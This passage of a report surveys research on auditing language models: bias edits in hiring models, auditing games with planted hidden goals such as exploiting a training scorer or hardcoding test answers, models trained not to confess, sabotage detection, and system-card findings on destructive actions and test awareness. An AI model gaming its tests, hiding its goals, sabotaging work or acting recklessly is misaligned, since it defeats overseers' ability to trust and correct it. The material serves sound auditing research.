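The side effects varied between models. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted for interview in the realistic setting.

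| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. This probably can't explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups moves the overall average by at most 6 points if both groups end up between their old rates. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as fairer, which would matter to an employer with a fixed number of interview slots. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points in any of the four models.

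The study is good evidence that an internal edit can remove a preference that written instructions leave in place. But the researchers found the bias by swapping names, not by looking inside the models, and they already knew which attributes to test. The edit doesn't show where the preference is, because it blurs race and gender everywhere in the network and so could work whether the preference was in queries, keys, flags or later layers. The edit suits attributes that a decision should ignore. Blurring brands in the same way could stop a shopping assistant from favouring one, but might also stop it from finding a brand the user asked for.

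Karvonen and Marks tried to predict bias from the model's internals. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the choice between "yes" and "no" in the simple setting. Models with more race and gender features among the top contributors seemed to show more bias in the realistic setting. A reliable link of this kind would let an auditor anticipate bias using prompts on which the model still looks fair. The researchers call the result only suggestive, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. The same approach gave inconsistent results when they tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail.

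A later behavioural audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), shows that such a bias can change direction from one model to the next. It tested 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap was 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and the 2026 model showed no gap. The wording of the task may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes preferences for women as widespread in current models, but cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations followed the gendered language of the job descriptions. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the test for each new model, using the actual job descriptions, and look for bias in both directions.

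### Tests on models with planted behaviours

To test how well an audit works, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They can train the behaviour into a model, then give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues did this with a model that had a secret goal of exploiting the scoring system used in training. Three of four human teams discovered the goal.

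People can't replay a game of finding a model's hidden goal once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. The agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, partly because a single agent tended to stick to its first ideas.

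In one run, the agent suspected from its interpretability tools that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this by testing the model. Nobody had told the agent what criterion to look for. An auditor of a shopping assistant would look for a similar kind of preference. According to Anthropic, interpretability and searching the training data were both key to success. But Anthropic had developed the agent on this same model, so its success rate may be unrepresentative.

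Testing on a single model can't show whether the tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, making 56 models. Some are slanted treatment of a topic or group, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or purely positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers. None of the 14 is a preference for one kind of item on a list.

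Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. The milder method used only good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tools.

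| Extra tool | Reads or changes internals | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

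The three best tools used only the model's text. Much of their success came from the helper model, since without it the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The five tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a method that decodes the model's predictions before the last layer, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe activations in words. After the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents, but it stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

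Internal tools helped the agent find one planted behaviour, a scepticism of AI regulation that appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because it showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the text-based tools raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work.

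In other cases, the tool gave a useful signal but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for the cheating. A human auditor who sees an unusual lean in a filter head would also have to work out the right hypothesis from it.

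A tool can also produce false evidence. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on those. Similarly, a shopping assistant steered towards disclosing its preferences could report ones it doesn't have, which would mislead an auditor who accepted its answers without checking them.

These results probably understate what a better auditor could do with internal tools, because a more capable agent might draw better conclusions from the same readings. But the test was generous in other ways. Every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals, because narrow training of this kind changes only a small part of the model's representations.

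Another experiment at Anthropic did include control models, although the audit relied on behaviour alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs.

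The agent had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but it lost those findings when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. An audit that averaged the readings of 79 filter heads over thousands of lists could miss a preference in the same way if the preference appeared in only a few kinds of list. The auditor should therefore look at the most extreme cases as well as the average.

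### Internals in developers' own audits

Developers have begun to examine a new model's internals when they assess it before release. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. The published conclusions are more about misconduct and whether the model recognizes that it is being tested than about which items it prefers.

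The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while carrying them out. An auditor with only a record of the actions could not distinguish this from a mistake. The conclusion still depends on interpreting the model's internal features, and a representation of wrongdoing can be present without influencing what the model does next.

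Anthropic measured how often Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was in a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the recognition to a particular choice the model made. The score was 6 or more in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

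The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's recognition that it was being tested changed its behaviour. A judge who connects an internal state with a choice has proposed a cause but hasn't checked it. To check it, researchers could suppress the model's representation of being in a test and run the same conversations again. In an audit for hidden preferences, they could do this with pairs of products whose brand names are swapped. If suppression increased the model's preference for one brand, the ordinary audit would have underestimated that preference.
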